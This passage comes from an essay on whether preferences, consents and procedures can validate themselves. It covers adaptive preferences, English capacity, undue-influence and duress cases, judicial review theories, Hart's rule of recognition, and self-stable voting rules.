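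- the use of the senses, imagination and thought;
- emotional attachment;
- practical reason, which includes planning one's own life;
- affiliation with others, on terms of equal dignity;
- concern for other species;
- play;
- control over one's political and material surroundings.

A government has to secure these opportunities but may not force anyone to use them, so someone with enough food can still fast. Nussbaum writes that when a society settles its basic principles, a habitual preference not to have one of the opportunities "will not count", while an equally habitual preference to have it will.

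Amartya Sen often cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, as evidence for looking beyond people's own reports. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent. Only 2.5 per cent of the widows called theirs ill, and none called it indifferent, although widows tended to be worse off in health and nutrition. A clinic that went by complaints would have treated the men first. A doctor's examination would be a better guide, because a widow's weight does not depend on what she has learned to expect. But an examination can't show that health matters more than contentment. That judgement has to come from Nussbaum's list of capabilities.

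### Whether preferences still have work to do

If the list already specifies what people should have, there seems little point in asking them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon sharpened this objection by arguing, as Nussbaum reports, that a desire matters in justifying an account of the good life for only two reasons. Satisfying it may bring pleasure, or the desire may direct attention to something worth having. In either case, the pleasure or the worthwhile thing provides the justification, not the desire itself.

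Nussbaum replies that what people reach out for deserves some weight simply because people are "active and striving beings". She uses "platonism" for the view that actual desire plays no part in showing something to be good, and thinks it shows disdain for what people learn from experience. Her example is a group of women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but did not consider themselves malnourished. After a government awareness programme, they protested to local officials and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were happy with the improvements and wouldn't have chosen to go back.

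A defence of the water supply that left out all this would be strange. But under Nussbaum's rule, the women's later demands count and their earlier contentment doesn't. If she counts only the preferences that agree with the list, their agreement can't support the list, for the same reason that guests' opinions on the eighth day couldn't support the retreat centre.

Her distinction between having an opportunity and using it offers a better reply. A government must secure certain opportunities whatever people prefer, and each person then decides what to do with them. Jayamma's contentment can't excuse how the kiln treats her, but nobody may make her apply for promotion. This reply works less well when money is short. If a village can afford clean water or a teacher but not both, someone has to rank them, because the list supports both. Officials who consult the villagers will then rely on preferences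 that deprivation helped to form.

### Who may help to write the list

The list itself needs a justification. Nussbaum starts from an intuitive idea of a life worthy of human dignity, tests it against people's moral judgements, and hopes that followers of different religions and philosophies can all endorse the result. She also gives informed desire a limited supporting role. She considers judgements more reliable when the people making them are respected as equals, free from intimidation, able to learn about the world, and secure against desperate want, but these conditions closely resemble items on her list.

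Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, describes the danger as a vicious circle in which people with reliable preferences decide what goes on the list, but their preferences are reliable only if they value what is on it. Nussbaum doesn't think a purely neutral procedure could avoid this, because she thinks an acceptable procedure already contains judgements about what is good. She discusses videos in which an Indian organisation of self-employed women showed other women what they could do. If the videos had taught women to hide in the house and expect beatings, she says, nobody would have called the resulting preferences an improvement.

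Begon proposes a less demanding entry requirement. People need to have had a central capability before their rejection of it counts, but they don't need to value it. If a woman has had the chance to earn her own living and thinks it unimportant, her view would count. This is an improvement because the procedure can now produce an answer that the list's supporters dislike.

A rule that discounts the views of people who have lacked a central capability can still allow two self-consistent answers about what belongs on the list of central capabilities. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether schooling belongs on the list, and it goes on only if nobody whose view counts objects. Forty of them went to school, and all forty think it essential. Of the sixty who didn't, fifty think it inessential. If schooling is on the list, the sixty have lacked a central capability, so their views don't count and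 the forty keep it on. If schooling is off the list, lacking it disqualifies nobody, and the fifty objectors keep it off.

Begon would presumably start with schooling on the list, since she begins from opportunities that people widely consider essential. That breaks the tie, but the result then depends on the initial consensus. It would help if the sixty tried schooling and an investigator checked whether their new opinion lasted after the lessons stopped, much as Elster would move the farm worker back to the country. But experience can also bias opinions. Nussbaum notes that privileged people get used to being pampered. Those who grew up with servants may sincerely find life without them undignified, and a rule that counted only the opinions of people who had had servants might put servants on the list.

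### Disagreeing with people without dismissing them

Treating someone's preferences as defective can also deny her standing as a judge of her own life. The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect for persons and argues that Nussbaum's account provides for only one. A programme might treat Jayamma as an equal citizen with a claim to fair wages and still ignore everything she says about how she wants to live.

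Elizabeth Barnes objects that if physical disability means lacking a central capability, Nussbaum's approach seems to imply that anyone content with a disabled life has merely adapted to a tragedy. Barnes would instead distrust preferences that result from social wrongs, such as an abused wife's wish to stay with her husband, and trust preferences about a person's intrinsic features, which she takes to include disability.

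Begon answers that the word "adaptive" conflates two criticisms. A preference may be a poor guide to a person's own interests or to what justice entitles people to. One of Sen's widows might eat too little because she cares more about feeding her children, or because she will need them to support her later. This may be rational in her circumstances, but her acceptance of hunger doesn't show that widows are entitled to less food than widowers. An official can therefore refuse to base policy on it without calling her irrational.

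Begon also denies that most disabled people's preferences would fail. A deaf person can use her senses fully enough for a dignified life, and if she lacks education or work, the reason is often that society is built for people who hear. Chronic pain is different, because it removes central capabilities however society treats the sufferer. This answers much of Barnes's complaint, but only if "the use of the senses" is read as not requiring all five. Many hearing people would once have read it differently, which is a good reason to let deaf people help interpret the list.

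Separating interests from entitlements also leaves open when a preference is bad for the person who has it. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone when judged from one point in her life and good for her when judged from another, because some experiences transform people. Unlike an independent list of entitlements, a standard of individual well-being has to resolve this conflict.

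Nussbaum points out that oppressed people have diagnosed adapted preferences among themselves. Jawaharlal Nehru, writing in a British prison, said that most Indians had come to accept British rule as natural and had developed the mentality of a good country-house servant. He made this diagnosis as part of a demand for independence. His example does less to justify the same diagnosis by foreign aid workers, who don't belong to the group they are diagnosing.

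In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, arose in conditions hostile to flourishing, and would probably change if the person examined it and had better conditions. Her standard of flourishing is deliberately minimal, and she wants people from different cultures to work it out together. She assumes that people generally want to flourish, so an apparently self-destructive choice needs an explanation.

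Khader treats a conflict with the standard as a reason to start talking to the person. An aid worker who finds a mother underfeeding herself should ask why. If the mother falsely believes that a woman can stay healthy while underfed, the aid worker might correct that belief. If the mother is making the best of too little food, the aid worker might bring more. The aid worker might also discover that she has misunderstood a local way of life.

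Using the standard only to decide when to scrutinize a preference partly answers each objection. The mother's explanation can change the verdict, so her preferences still matter. A rough standard is also easier to justify when a mistake leads to an unnecessary conversation rather than the loss of a right. The scrutiny still lowers her standing somewhat, since aid workers question poor women about their choices far more often than anyone questions the rich.

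Khader's test is difficult to apply to a woman who listens, understands and doesn't change her mind. If the aid worker can always reply that she *would* change it in still better conditions, nothing she says can end the suspicion that her preference is adapted to deprivation. The test works better if the aid worker decides beforehand what she could say or do to end it.

### Whether adaptation is ever the fault

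Some philosophers doubt that a preference should be discounted because it is adaptive. Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many preferences others have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates the good ones from the bad by whether the person endorses them on reflection, which again raises the question of what makes that reflection trustworthy.

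Dorsey (2018) goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, arguing that if the usual examples are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic. Two comparisons suggest why one might agree with him. Nussbaum's opera ambitions shrank to fit her prospects, and nothing was wrong with that. A woman at Jayamma's kiln, on the other hand, might accept the wages because a preacher has persuaded her that women deserve less, even though she could easily get better-paid work. Her wants wouldn't have shrunk to fit her options, but her acceptance would be no better a defence of the wages than Jayamma's. The injustice of the pay, or a false belief about what women deserve, seems to explain what is wrong in both her case and Jayamma's.

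The comparisons don't quite prove that adaptation explains nothing. A spark is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fire, but sparks do cause fires when gas is present. Adaptation might likewise do harm only under certain conditions. Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, responds to Dorsey's challenge by trying to identify an irrationality in the problematic cases.

If Dorsey is right, a filter that rejects preferences simply for being adaptive has no justification. It would reject the contentment of everyone who has sensibly given up on opera, and accept the view of the preacher's follower. His argument would not yet rule out other filters based on a preference's causal history, because an objection to deceiving converts doesn't depend on their having adapted to anything. But defenders of those filters would also have to say whether the history itself discredits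 the preference or only tends to accompany something else that does.

Adaptation can still be a warning sign, just as courts look harder at a will when the main beneficiary helped to prepare it. It can also make a preference uninformative without making it bad. If workers who see no hope of better pay accept unfair wages almost as readily as fair ones, Jayamma's acceptance, like the convert's approval, is weak evidence that her wages are fair. An official can set her answer aside for that reason without finding fault with her. Dorsey could agree, since the preacher's follower would also accept the wages whether or not they were fair. But the official still needs a standard of fair pay to find out whether the kiln pays women fairly.

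## How law tests consent and political will

A judge deciding whether someone freely agreed to a deal has no benchmark for her answer comparable to a fair wage. The judge can usually examine only how she came to agree. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) helps show how much that examination can establish. It sorts procedures by whether anyone can identify the right result without them, and whether they are sure to reach it.

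When several people share a cake, the right result is equal slices. If the person who cuts must take the last slice, she will cut equally to get as much as she can. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice, because an independent standard defines the right result and the procedure is certain to reach it. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime, but juries can make mistakes even when everyone follows the rules. A fair gamble is an example of pure procedural justice. No division of the money is right in advance, but if the players bet voluntarily, at fair odds and without cheating, whatever each has at the end is fair. Rawls added that they must actually play, because someone who could have won money fairly is not thereby entitled to take it.

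Under pure procedural justice, the results of a gamble are fair because the gamble was fair. Although this can look like self-certification, anyone can check for loaded dice without knowing who won. It is harder to check that the players bet voluntarily. The gamble can't establish this, so consent needs a separate test, and English law has several.

### Whether a patient can weigh what she knows

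One test concerns mental capacity, the ability to make a particular decision. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, everyone must assume that an adult has capacity unless someone shows that she probably lacks it. An unwise choice is not enough to show this. She lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain makes her unable to do one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, "use or weigh" it in deciding, or communicate her decision.

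In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V*, the judge MacDonald (2015) had to apply this test to a woman he called C. She had built her life around looks, money and parties, and wanted it to "sparkle". After losing her business, her home and a long-term relationship, she took a paracetamol overdose that damaged her kidneys, and she needed dialysis three times a week. One doctor put her chance of recovering kidney function at 85 to 95 per cent, though he thought it would fall below 20 per cent if she had not recovered within three months. C refused further dialysis, knowing that she would die without it.

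The hospital accepted that she could understand and retain the relevant information and communicate a decision, so the court had to decide whether she could use or weigh her prognosis. Two psychiatrists thought she couldn't. One of them, Dr R, was looking for a "balanced, nuanced, used and weighed position". The other noted that she seemed unable to consider alternative futures or see the situation from her daughters' perspective.

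MacDonald disagreed and found that the hospital had not proved incapacity. He distinguished being unable to weigh a fact from considering it and giving it no weight. C had told a third psychiatrist that she knew she could get better but did not want to. When a lawyer's representative asked whether she would still refuse treatment if she knew she would recover, she said yes. The medical records also showed that her doctors had often described her prognosis as uncertain, so she was not pessimistic simply because she refused to listen. Her other reasons included pain, exhaustion and a long-standing fear of permanent dialysis.

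Disapproval could easily have influenced the psychiatrists' reasoning. Most people see a good prognosis as a very strong reason to continue treatment, so when C kept refusing, the psychiatrists could easily have concluded that she was unable to weigh the prognosis. That inference treats a disagreement about values as a lack of ability. An assessor can guard against this by asking whether he would have doubted the same reasoning if it had led the patient to accept treatment. The stakes may also affect whose capacity gets assessed. C had earlier refused medication for breast cancer because it made her fat, and apparently nobody questioned her capacity then.

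In *Unreasonable reasons*, Banner (2012) argues that assessors can't avoid judging how a person ought to use information. If a man hears that a lorry is speeding towards him and steps in front of it, we conclude that he failed to use the warning, because we assume he wants to live. Banner asks for reasonable relations between what a person has been told, what he believes and values, and what he decides, but she does not require the decision to be good.

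Even this modest standard can be hard to apply. Banner describes a depressed woman with a personality disorder who refused food and explained her reasons clearly. The judge treated her "acute self-analysis" as grounds for doubting that she had made a true choice. If lucid reasons suggest incapacity just as confused ones do, a patient cannot show that she has capacity by explaining her reasons.

Banner also warns that clinicians must identify the mental impairment before they assess the decision. Otherwise they could diagnose a disorder from someone's unusual values and then discount those values as symptoms of it. C's case came close to this circular reasoning. One psychiatrist diagnosed a personality disorder partly from her life history, while Dr R admitted that psychiatrists have no validated tool for measuring a normal personality. MacDonald said that even if C had been unable to weigh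 her prognosis, he would have struggled to decide whether the cause was a disorder or stubbornness.

Structured interviews make assessors more consistent, but they don't provide an independent standard. As Banner points out, researchers calibrate these interviews against the judgement of expert clinicians. Two assessors who use the same interview may agree because both have reproduced the experts' bias.

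A court has stronger grounds for discounting a choice when it rests on a false belief. Hass (2022), in *Reasoning and reversibility in capacity law*, describes Ms T, who refused a blood transfusion because she believed her blood was evil and would make the new blood evil too. The court gave this reason no weight. Hass argues that even a preference for true beliefs is a value judgement, and that enforcing it affects how people's lives go. That is right, but a court can reject the claim about evil blood without judging how much a life without parties is worth, which is the judgement C's psychiatrists risked making.

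A test that checked only facts and consistency would still miss some disorders. In *Hidden Substance*, Freyenhagen and O'Shea argue that tests relying only on values the patient does or would accept will wrongly pass some people with depression or anorexia, because these illnesses can affect how people judge what matters. The choice is therefore between a neutral test that may accept decisions caused by illness and a less neutral one that may treat eccentricity as illness.

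Coggon and Kong (2021), in *From Best Interests to Better Interests*, report that Lord Brennan proposed an amendment in Parliament to invalidate decisions that a doctor or court thought "wholly irrational", as well as decisions against the public interest in preserving life. The amendment failed, and ministers defended unwise decisions as part of being autonomous. But once a court finds that someone lacks capacity, others must decide in her best interests. They have to consider her wishes and values, but Coggon and Kong find that judges also rely on objective values and may give the person's own no weight. The finding about capacity therefore matters a great deal, even though the line between having and lacking it is uncertain.

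Hass suggests reducing the harm from mistakes by preferring, where possible, treatment that leaves the patient able to bring about what she originally wanted at a later date. This would have been of limited help to C, because her doctors said that dialysing her against her will would require sedating her almost to unconsciousness each time.

A capacity hearing is best understood as an imperfect procedure. There was presumably a fact about whether C could weigh her prognosis, but nobody had a sure way of establishing it. MacDonald called the evidence finely balanced, so he applied the presumption of capacity. He did not need to think her decision wise.

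### When trust calls for an explanation

A competent woman who understands a document may still sign it because someone she trusts has abused that trust. English courts can set such transactions aside for undue influence. The House of Lords set out the modern rules in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided eight joined appeals, most about wives who had offered the family home as security for their husbands' debts.

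A wife who has no direct evidence of what her husband said to her can still try to prove undue influence. She must show that she relied on him in financial matters, and that the transaction calls for an explanation because ordinary motives don't readily account for it. If she does, the burden of producing evidence shifts to the person defending the transaction. That person may show that she received independent advice, though Lord Nicholls pointed out that someone can understand a transaction perfectly and still be under another person's influence. If the evidence offered in response is inadequate, the court may infer undue influence.

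The court looks at the relationship and the transaction, which outsiders can examine, and requires an explanation from the person who benefited or wants to enforce the deal. It therefore doesn't have to define a free will or rely on the wife's approval at the time, which the influence may have produced.

The phrase "calls for an explanation" still depends on a view of what people ordinarily do. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined an Anglican sisterhood, taken vows of poverty and obedience, and given its superior most of her property. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. The Court of Appeal held that the gifts were open to challenge for undue influence. Ordinary motives will always seem inadequate to explain a gift that large, so the test is more likely to cast doubt on gifts made from unusual religious commitment than on conventional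 presents. But the rule against outside advice was grounds for suspicion regardless of one's view of convents.

She lost because she sued about six years after leaving. She had taken legal advice in that time, and two of the three judges treated her inaction as acceptance of the gifts. Her inaction was better evidence of acceptance than the approval of a convert who is still in a group, because she had left and could consult whomever she liked.

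Banks face a different problem, since they usually know little about a couple's private dealings. Ho (2002), in *Undue Influence*, explains that a spouse can escape a guarantee if the bank had constructive notice of the undue influence, meaning the law treats the bank as having known about it. The aim is to protect vulnerable people while letting banks enforce their loans. Under the *Etridge* rules, a bank is "on inquiry", and so must take precautions, whenever one spouse offers to guarantee the other's debts. It should contact the wife directly, give a solicitor the relevant financial information, and get the solicitor's written confirmation that he has advised her. The solicitor should meet her without her husband, explain the risks, and make clear that she may refuse.

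The Supreme Court extended these precautions to joint loans used partly to pay one partner's debts in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025). Ms Waller-Edwards owned a house worth about £600,000 with no mortgage and had £150,000 in savings. Her new partner, a property developer, persuaded her to exchange them for a house he was building, according to Stanyer in the Law Gazette. They later took out a joint loan, about £39,500 of which paid his own debts. The lower courts had treated the loan as ordinary joint borrowing. The Supreme Court held that a lender is on inquiry in any such non-commercial loan if more than a trivial part pays off one borrower's debts and so might not benefit the other.

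A bank can apply this rule from its own paperwork, without assessing the relationship. The result is close to pure procedural justice, because a bank that properly takes the required steps can normally enforce the loan even if the wife was in fact under her husband's influence. Between husband and wife, however, the outcome still depends on whether he abused her trust. Her signature can therefore count as consent in her dealings with the bank, and she can still challenge it in a dispute with her husband.

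### What a threat is measured against

The woman who hands her purse to a robber is competent and doesn't trust him. The law uses duress to explain why her agreement doesn't count, and this requires a way to distinguish threats from offers. A threat, unlike an offer, makes a person worse off if she refuses, so the distinction depends on the baseline used to judge whether she is worse off.

In "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick proposed comparing a proposal's consequences with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. He noted that "expected" can mean either what will probably happen or what morality requires. Suppose a slave owner who beats a slave every day promises one morning not to beat him if he does an extra task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the owner ought to do. Nozick suggested using the baseline that the recipient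 prefers when the two differ.

Nozick's suggestion gives the right answer for a slave who hates being beaten. But it makes the test of coercion depend on the slave's preferences, which oppression can alter. If he had come to believe that he deserved his daily beating, the test might count the owner's threat as an offer. A moral baseline avoids this problem because the slave's right not to be beaten does not depend on what he thinks he deserves.

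Alan Wertheimer defended such a baseline in *Coercion* (1987). In his view, a proposal is coercive only if it would leave the recipient worse off than she has a right to be and if she has no reasonable alternative to accepting. If a passer-by demands a fortune to save a drowning swimmer, whether he is making a threat depends on whether he already has a duty to save her. People who agree on every fact about the swimmer's situation could still disagree about whether he has that duty.

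The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to defining freedom in terms of rights. Nozick had argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that other people's actions make my choice non-voluntary only if they had no right to act as they did. Cohen replied that a murderer locked up after a fair trial is plainly unfree, even though nobody has violated his rights. He also argued that one defence of private property is circular. Suppose someone defends property rights because they protect freedom, and a trespasser objects that the owner's fence limits his freedom. The defender answers that it doesn't, because the trespasser had no right to cross the land. This answer assumes the owner's right, which the appeal to freedom was supposed to justify.

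Cohen's objection succeeds against anyone who justifies rights by freedom and then defines freedom by those rights, but it does not show that every moral baseline is circular. Wertheimer's account avoids the circle if the relevant rights have some other basis. Its drawback is that disputes about whether someone was coerced become disputes about what people owe each other.

Courts have an advantage over philosophers here because criminal law and contract law already give people rights. A threat to break someone's legs is unlawful regardless of the law of duress. The difficult cases arise when a company threatens to do something lawful.

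The Supreme Court considered such a threat in *Times Travel v Pakistan International Airlines* (2021). Times Travel was a small Birmingham agency that depended on selling the airline's tickets to Pakistan. Many agents claimed that the airline owed them commission. The airline lawfully gave notice to end its agents' contracts, cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, and offered a new contract if the agency gave up its past claims. Times Travel signed and later sued, arguing economic duress. The court unanimously ruled against it, but the judges disagreed about what makes lawful pressure "illegitimate".

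Lord Hodge, writing for the majority, said that courts should find duress in a lawful threat only rarely, when the conduct is unconscionable. He looked to conduct that earlier courts had condemned, such as exploiting knowledge of someone's crime or using illegitimate means to make a person vulnerable. Lord Burrows would have asked whether the airline had deliberately increased the agency's vulnerability and then demanded the waiver in bad faith, without honestly believing that it had a defence to the claims. Times Travel failed on this test too, because the trial judge had found that the airline honestly believed it owed nothing.

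Lord Burrows's test relies more on a question of fact, since the airline's emails might show what its managers believed, but deciding that bad faith matters is still a moral judgment. Lord Hodge thought that bad faith alone should not undo a commercial bargain, because companies often use their stronger bargaining position and need to know which contracts will stand. Neither judge could settle the question by asking whether Times Travel had consented, because the meaning of "illegitimate" determined whether its consent was valid.

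### Correcting the process without choosing the result

Democracies have to combine millions of choices, including some made out of prejudice. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued that unelected judges should correct the political process rather than replace voters' values with their own. He compared a judge to a referee, who penalises unfair play but doesn't step in because the wrong team has scored. On his view, judges should protect voting and free speech so that the people in power can't keep others out, and should intervene when a majority disadvantages a minority out of hostility.

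Whether that leaves an independent standard depends on why democracy matters. *The Proceduralist Case for Judicial Review* (Charles, 2013) contrasts two accounts. Instrumentalists value democratic procedures because they tend to produce just decisions, so an election, like a trial, is an imperfect way to reach a just result. Pure proceduralists hold that decisions are legitimate because the procedure produced them, so an election is more like a gamble. But pure proceduralism seems to allow a majority to elect a dictator.

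Charles thinks proceduralists can resist that conclusion without judging results. They can let a majority hand over power only if other procedures are suitable for the issues concerned, the new decision-making procedure is fair, and its strengths suit the decisions it will make. He argues that a constitutional court deciding questions of rights can meet these conditions, but a dictator can't. Applying the conditions still requires value judgements, but people can make them without knowing which laws the court will uphold.

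In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin proposed counting personal preferences, about what one will have or enjoy oneself, but not external preferences, about what others should get. Suppose Ana and Ben want the same grant equally, and twenty neighbours want Ben to get it because they despise Ana's religion. A simple count favours Ben 21 to 1, but the count is 1 to 1 if officials ignore the neighbours' external preferences. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences would be a form of double counting and would make Ana's chances depend on how much others respected her.

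H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher, denied that anyone is counted twice, since each neighbour has one preference and it counts once. His arithmetic seems right. Dworkin's better argument is that a government fails to treat Ana as an equal if it gives her less because others despise her. But this argument relies on a principle of equality, not on a defect in how the neighbours formed their wishes. It also requires officials to separate the two kinds of preference, which is hard because they can combine. A white student may want a whites-only college because he enjoys the company he expects to find there, so even his personal preference depends on prejudice. Dworkin accepted that officials usually can't separate the two, and saw this as a reason to protect people through rights instead.

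Chang would also exclude malicious satisfactions from social welfare, but not when everyone agrees. He gives priority to the Pareto principle, which holds that if every person prefers one outcome to another, society should rank it higher too. On his view, fairness matters only when it protects someone who is willing to invoke it. This avoids imposing fairness on people who unanimously reject it, but it makes it very important whether a victim agrees freely. A court would need something like the tests for duress and undue influence to decide that.

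Laurence Tribe attacked Ely's attempt to separate process from substance in "The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories" (1980). Hostility to a group doesn't always show that the process has failed. Most legislators dislike burglars, for example, but no court should strike down a burglary law for that reason. Ely answered that such laws have the obvious and substantial purpose of protecting people's homes. Tribe replied that judges need a theory of rights to recognise a defect in the process, because they can call some hostility prejudice only if they already think the group's conduct or way of life deserves protection.

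Tribe's argument is strongest where Ely asks judges to look for prejudice. Judges can identify other defects in the political process with less controversial judgements. If one electoral district has 10,000 voters, another has 100,000, and each elects one member, a vote in the smaller district has ten times the weight. A judge who calls this unfair has to believe that votes should be equal, but she doesn't need an opinion about the laws those members will pass. Ely can't avoid relying on substantive values, but some of them are independent of the result under review.

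### Where legal validity stops

These tests have legal force only if a further rule gives it to them. Hart traced a chain of such rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A council's by-law is valid because a minister's order authorised it. The order is valid because a statute authorised the minister to make it, and the statute is valid because British officials accept the rule that what Parliament enacts is law. Hart called this last rule the rule of recognition. It exists because judges and other officials use it to identify the law and criticise colleagues who depart from it.

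Hart held that the rule of recognition is neither valid nor invalid, because validity means meeting the tests it contains. He compared it to the metre bar in Paris, once the ultimate test of whether any measurement in metres was correct. It would be confused to say that people merely assume the bar is correct, since there is no further test of whether it is.

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist, stopped the same regress differently. He held that no fact about what people do can establish what they ought to do, so official practice couldn't be the final source of a legal duty. Anyone who treats a legal system as binding must therefore presuppose a basic norm, roughly that people ought to act as the historically first constitution prescribes. Kelsen thought it made sense to presuppose this only for a system that people generally obey, but he didn't think the norm binds them because they obey. Hart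 replied that if officials already follow a constitution, a further norm requiring them to obey it adds nothing.

Hart's account also seems circular, because officials' practice creates the rule of recognition, but legal rules determine who the officials are. This does little harm in a settled country, where an observer can see whose orders the police carry out and which judgments people obey. During a revolution there may be two sets of judges, each official under its own side's rule. As with the gambler, both answers are self-consistent. General obedience may eventually settle which system exists, but it will favour whoever won.

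Pakistan's Supreme Court faced this circularity in *State v Dosso* (1958), after President Iskander Mirza had scrapped the constitution and declared martial law. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir relied on Hans Kelsen's legal theory to hold that a successful revolution creates its own legality. On the night of the judgment, General Ayub Khan removed Mirza and replaced him. In *Asma Jilani v Government of the Punjab* (1972), the court rejected *Dosso* and called a later military ruler, Yahya Khan, a usurper, but he had lost power by then. Munir's test favours whoever seized power most recently, just as asking converts whether they now approve of their conversion favours whatever influence last changed their minds.

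The mistake was to treat a description of the effective legal order as a justification for it. Hart distinguished the two. He wrote that officials might accept the rule of recognition out of self-interest or habit, without thinking it morally right, and that a society whose other members merely obey might be like sheep on the way to the slaughterhouse. The officials' acceptance can show which rules are law in that society, but whether anyone ought to obey them depends on reasons such as fair elections, protection of basic rights, or the danger of having no settled law.

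Even without moral authority, an agreed stopping point lets people end a dispute without agreeing on its merits. Dr R told the court he would accept its decision if it found C had capacity. He could do so and still believe the judge was wrong about her.

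## Procedures and principles that must pass their own test

Some stopping points include a procedure for replacing them. Under section 88 of Denmark's constitution, an amendment must pass parliament, pass again after an election, and then win a referendum with the support of a majority of those voting and at least 40 per cent of the electorate. In 1969 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross asked what happens if the Danes use section 88 to replace section 88.

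Suppose lawmakers follow a constitution's amendment clause to the letter and adopt a new one that lets a simple majority in parliament amend the constitution. The new clause seems to owe its validity to the old one, yet it allows amendments by a procedure the old one rules out. Ross compared this to an argument whose conclusion contradicts one of its premises, which can't happen in a valid argument from consistent premises.

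Lawyers accept such amendments, and he tried to explain why rather than conclude that the amendments are void. His explanation was an unwritten norm that people should obey the authority set up by section 88 until it names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. Nobody can use section 88 to amend that norm, so it is a stopping point much like Hart's rule of recognition. Hart saw no contradiction to resolve, because the old and new procedures apply at different times.

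British judges have faced a similar case. An Act of 1911 let the House of Commons pass most bills without the House of Lords' consent after a delay of two years. In 1949 the Commons used that procedure to cut the delay to one year. Opponents of a ban on fox hunting later argued that the 1949 change was invalid, but nine law lords unanimously rejected the argument in 2005.

People can therefore lawfully use a rule's own procedure to replace it. But a rule's survival under that procedure is not always evidence in its favor. If the Danes voted on section 88 under section 88 and kept it, the result would be evidence for the section only if they would probably have dropped a worse one.

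### Voting rules that survive a vote on themselves

Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study which voting rules a society would keep if it used each rule to vote on whether to replace it. In their model, a group repeatedly chooses between the status quo and a change, and a voting rule is a threshold, *s*, the number of votes a change needs to pass. A rule is *self-stable* if, for every other threshold, fewer than *s* people prefer that threshold to *s*.

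In an invented club of five members, two think that a change should need 3 votes, two think 4, and one thinks 5. Each member likes a threshold less the further it is from her ideal in either direction. The table shows what happens if the club votes on its threshold.

| Current threshold | Most popular rival | Members who prefer the rival | Votes needed to switch | Does the threshold survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
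| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | Yes |

The test eliminates simple majority rule in a club where most members find simple majorities too lax. But it leaves two thresholds, and the survival of 5 doesn't show that the members like it, since four of them would prefer 4 and a single member can block the change. The more votes a change needs, the fewer members it takes to keep the existing rule, so this kind of self-approval favours rules that are hard to change.

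In other clubs, no threshold is stable. Suppose three members of a five-member club think 2 votes should be enough and the other two think 3. Under a threshold of 3, the three who want 2 can switch to it, and then the two who want 3 can switch back. Everyone prefers 3 to anything higher and 2 to anything lower, so the members would vote to replace any other threshold too.

Many constitutions avoid this by setting a separate threshold for amendments. If the second club required four votes to change its ordinary threshold, it would keep whichever threshold it started with, 2 or 3, because neither side has four members. Barberà and Jackson prove that every society in their model has some self-stable pair of rules, one for ordinary business and one for amendments, although a familiar pair such as one-half and two-thirds may not be self-stable. They apply the same amendment threshold to changes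 in the amendment rule itself and at every higher level, which ends the regress by bringing back Ross's self-amending clause.

Until 2000, school bonds in California needed two-thirds of the vote. This requirement was unstable because a bare majority could change it through a ballot proposition. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55 per cent that year, but passed with only 53.4 per cent of the vote, which was below even the new threshold.

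Barberà and Jackson say they want to explain which constitutions last, not which are better. Their model does contain a reason to favor majority rule, but it comes from how voters form their views about thresholds. Each voter knows only how likely she is to support a future change, and she wants to be on the winning side. Suppose there are five voters, all equally likely to support the change. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 matters only when exactly two of them support it. A given voter has a 2/5 chance of being one of those two, so she is more likely to be an opponent and gains from the higher threshold. Raising it from 3 to 4 matters only when exactly three support the change. She is then a supporter with probability 3/5, so she would rather leave the threshold at 3.

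All five voters therefore prefer simple majority rule, because it gives each of them the best chance of getting her way. That counts in the rule's favour whether or not anyone votes on it. The rule would pass such a vote, but passing would not add to the case for it.

### Rules that always choose themselves

A self-stable rule only has to avoid defeat by a rival. Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, set a harder test. A group uses a rule to pick from a list of rules, and the rule passes if the group picks that same rule.

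Suppose nine people are choosing a site for a library. Four rank the park first, the station second and the mill third. Three rank the station first, then the mill, then the park. Two rank the mill first, then the station, then the park. Under plurality voting, the site with the most first places wins, so the park wins with four votes. But the station would win a runoff between the top two sites by five votes to four, because the mill's two supporters prefer it to the park.

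Now the nine use plurality voting to choose between plurality voting and the runoff. If each person votes for the rule that leads to the site she prefers, the runoff wins by five to four. Plurality voting fails Koray's test because the people using it would choose another rule.

A rule is *universally self-selective* if it passes this test whatever the voters' rankings and whichever rivals are on the list. Koray proved that, among rules that are both neutral and unanimous, the only universally self-selective ones are dictatorial. These terms have precise meanings:

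- A *neutral* rule treats the options alike, so if everyone swapped the park and the mill in their rankings, the results for those two sites would swap too.
- A *unanimous* rule picks any option that everyone ranks first.
- A *dictatorial* rule always picks the favourite of one particular person, whatever the others want.

Koray's theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order, without ties, and that the rival rules are also neutral. The runoff selected itself over plurality, but the theorem implies that it must fail to select itself in some other case.

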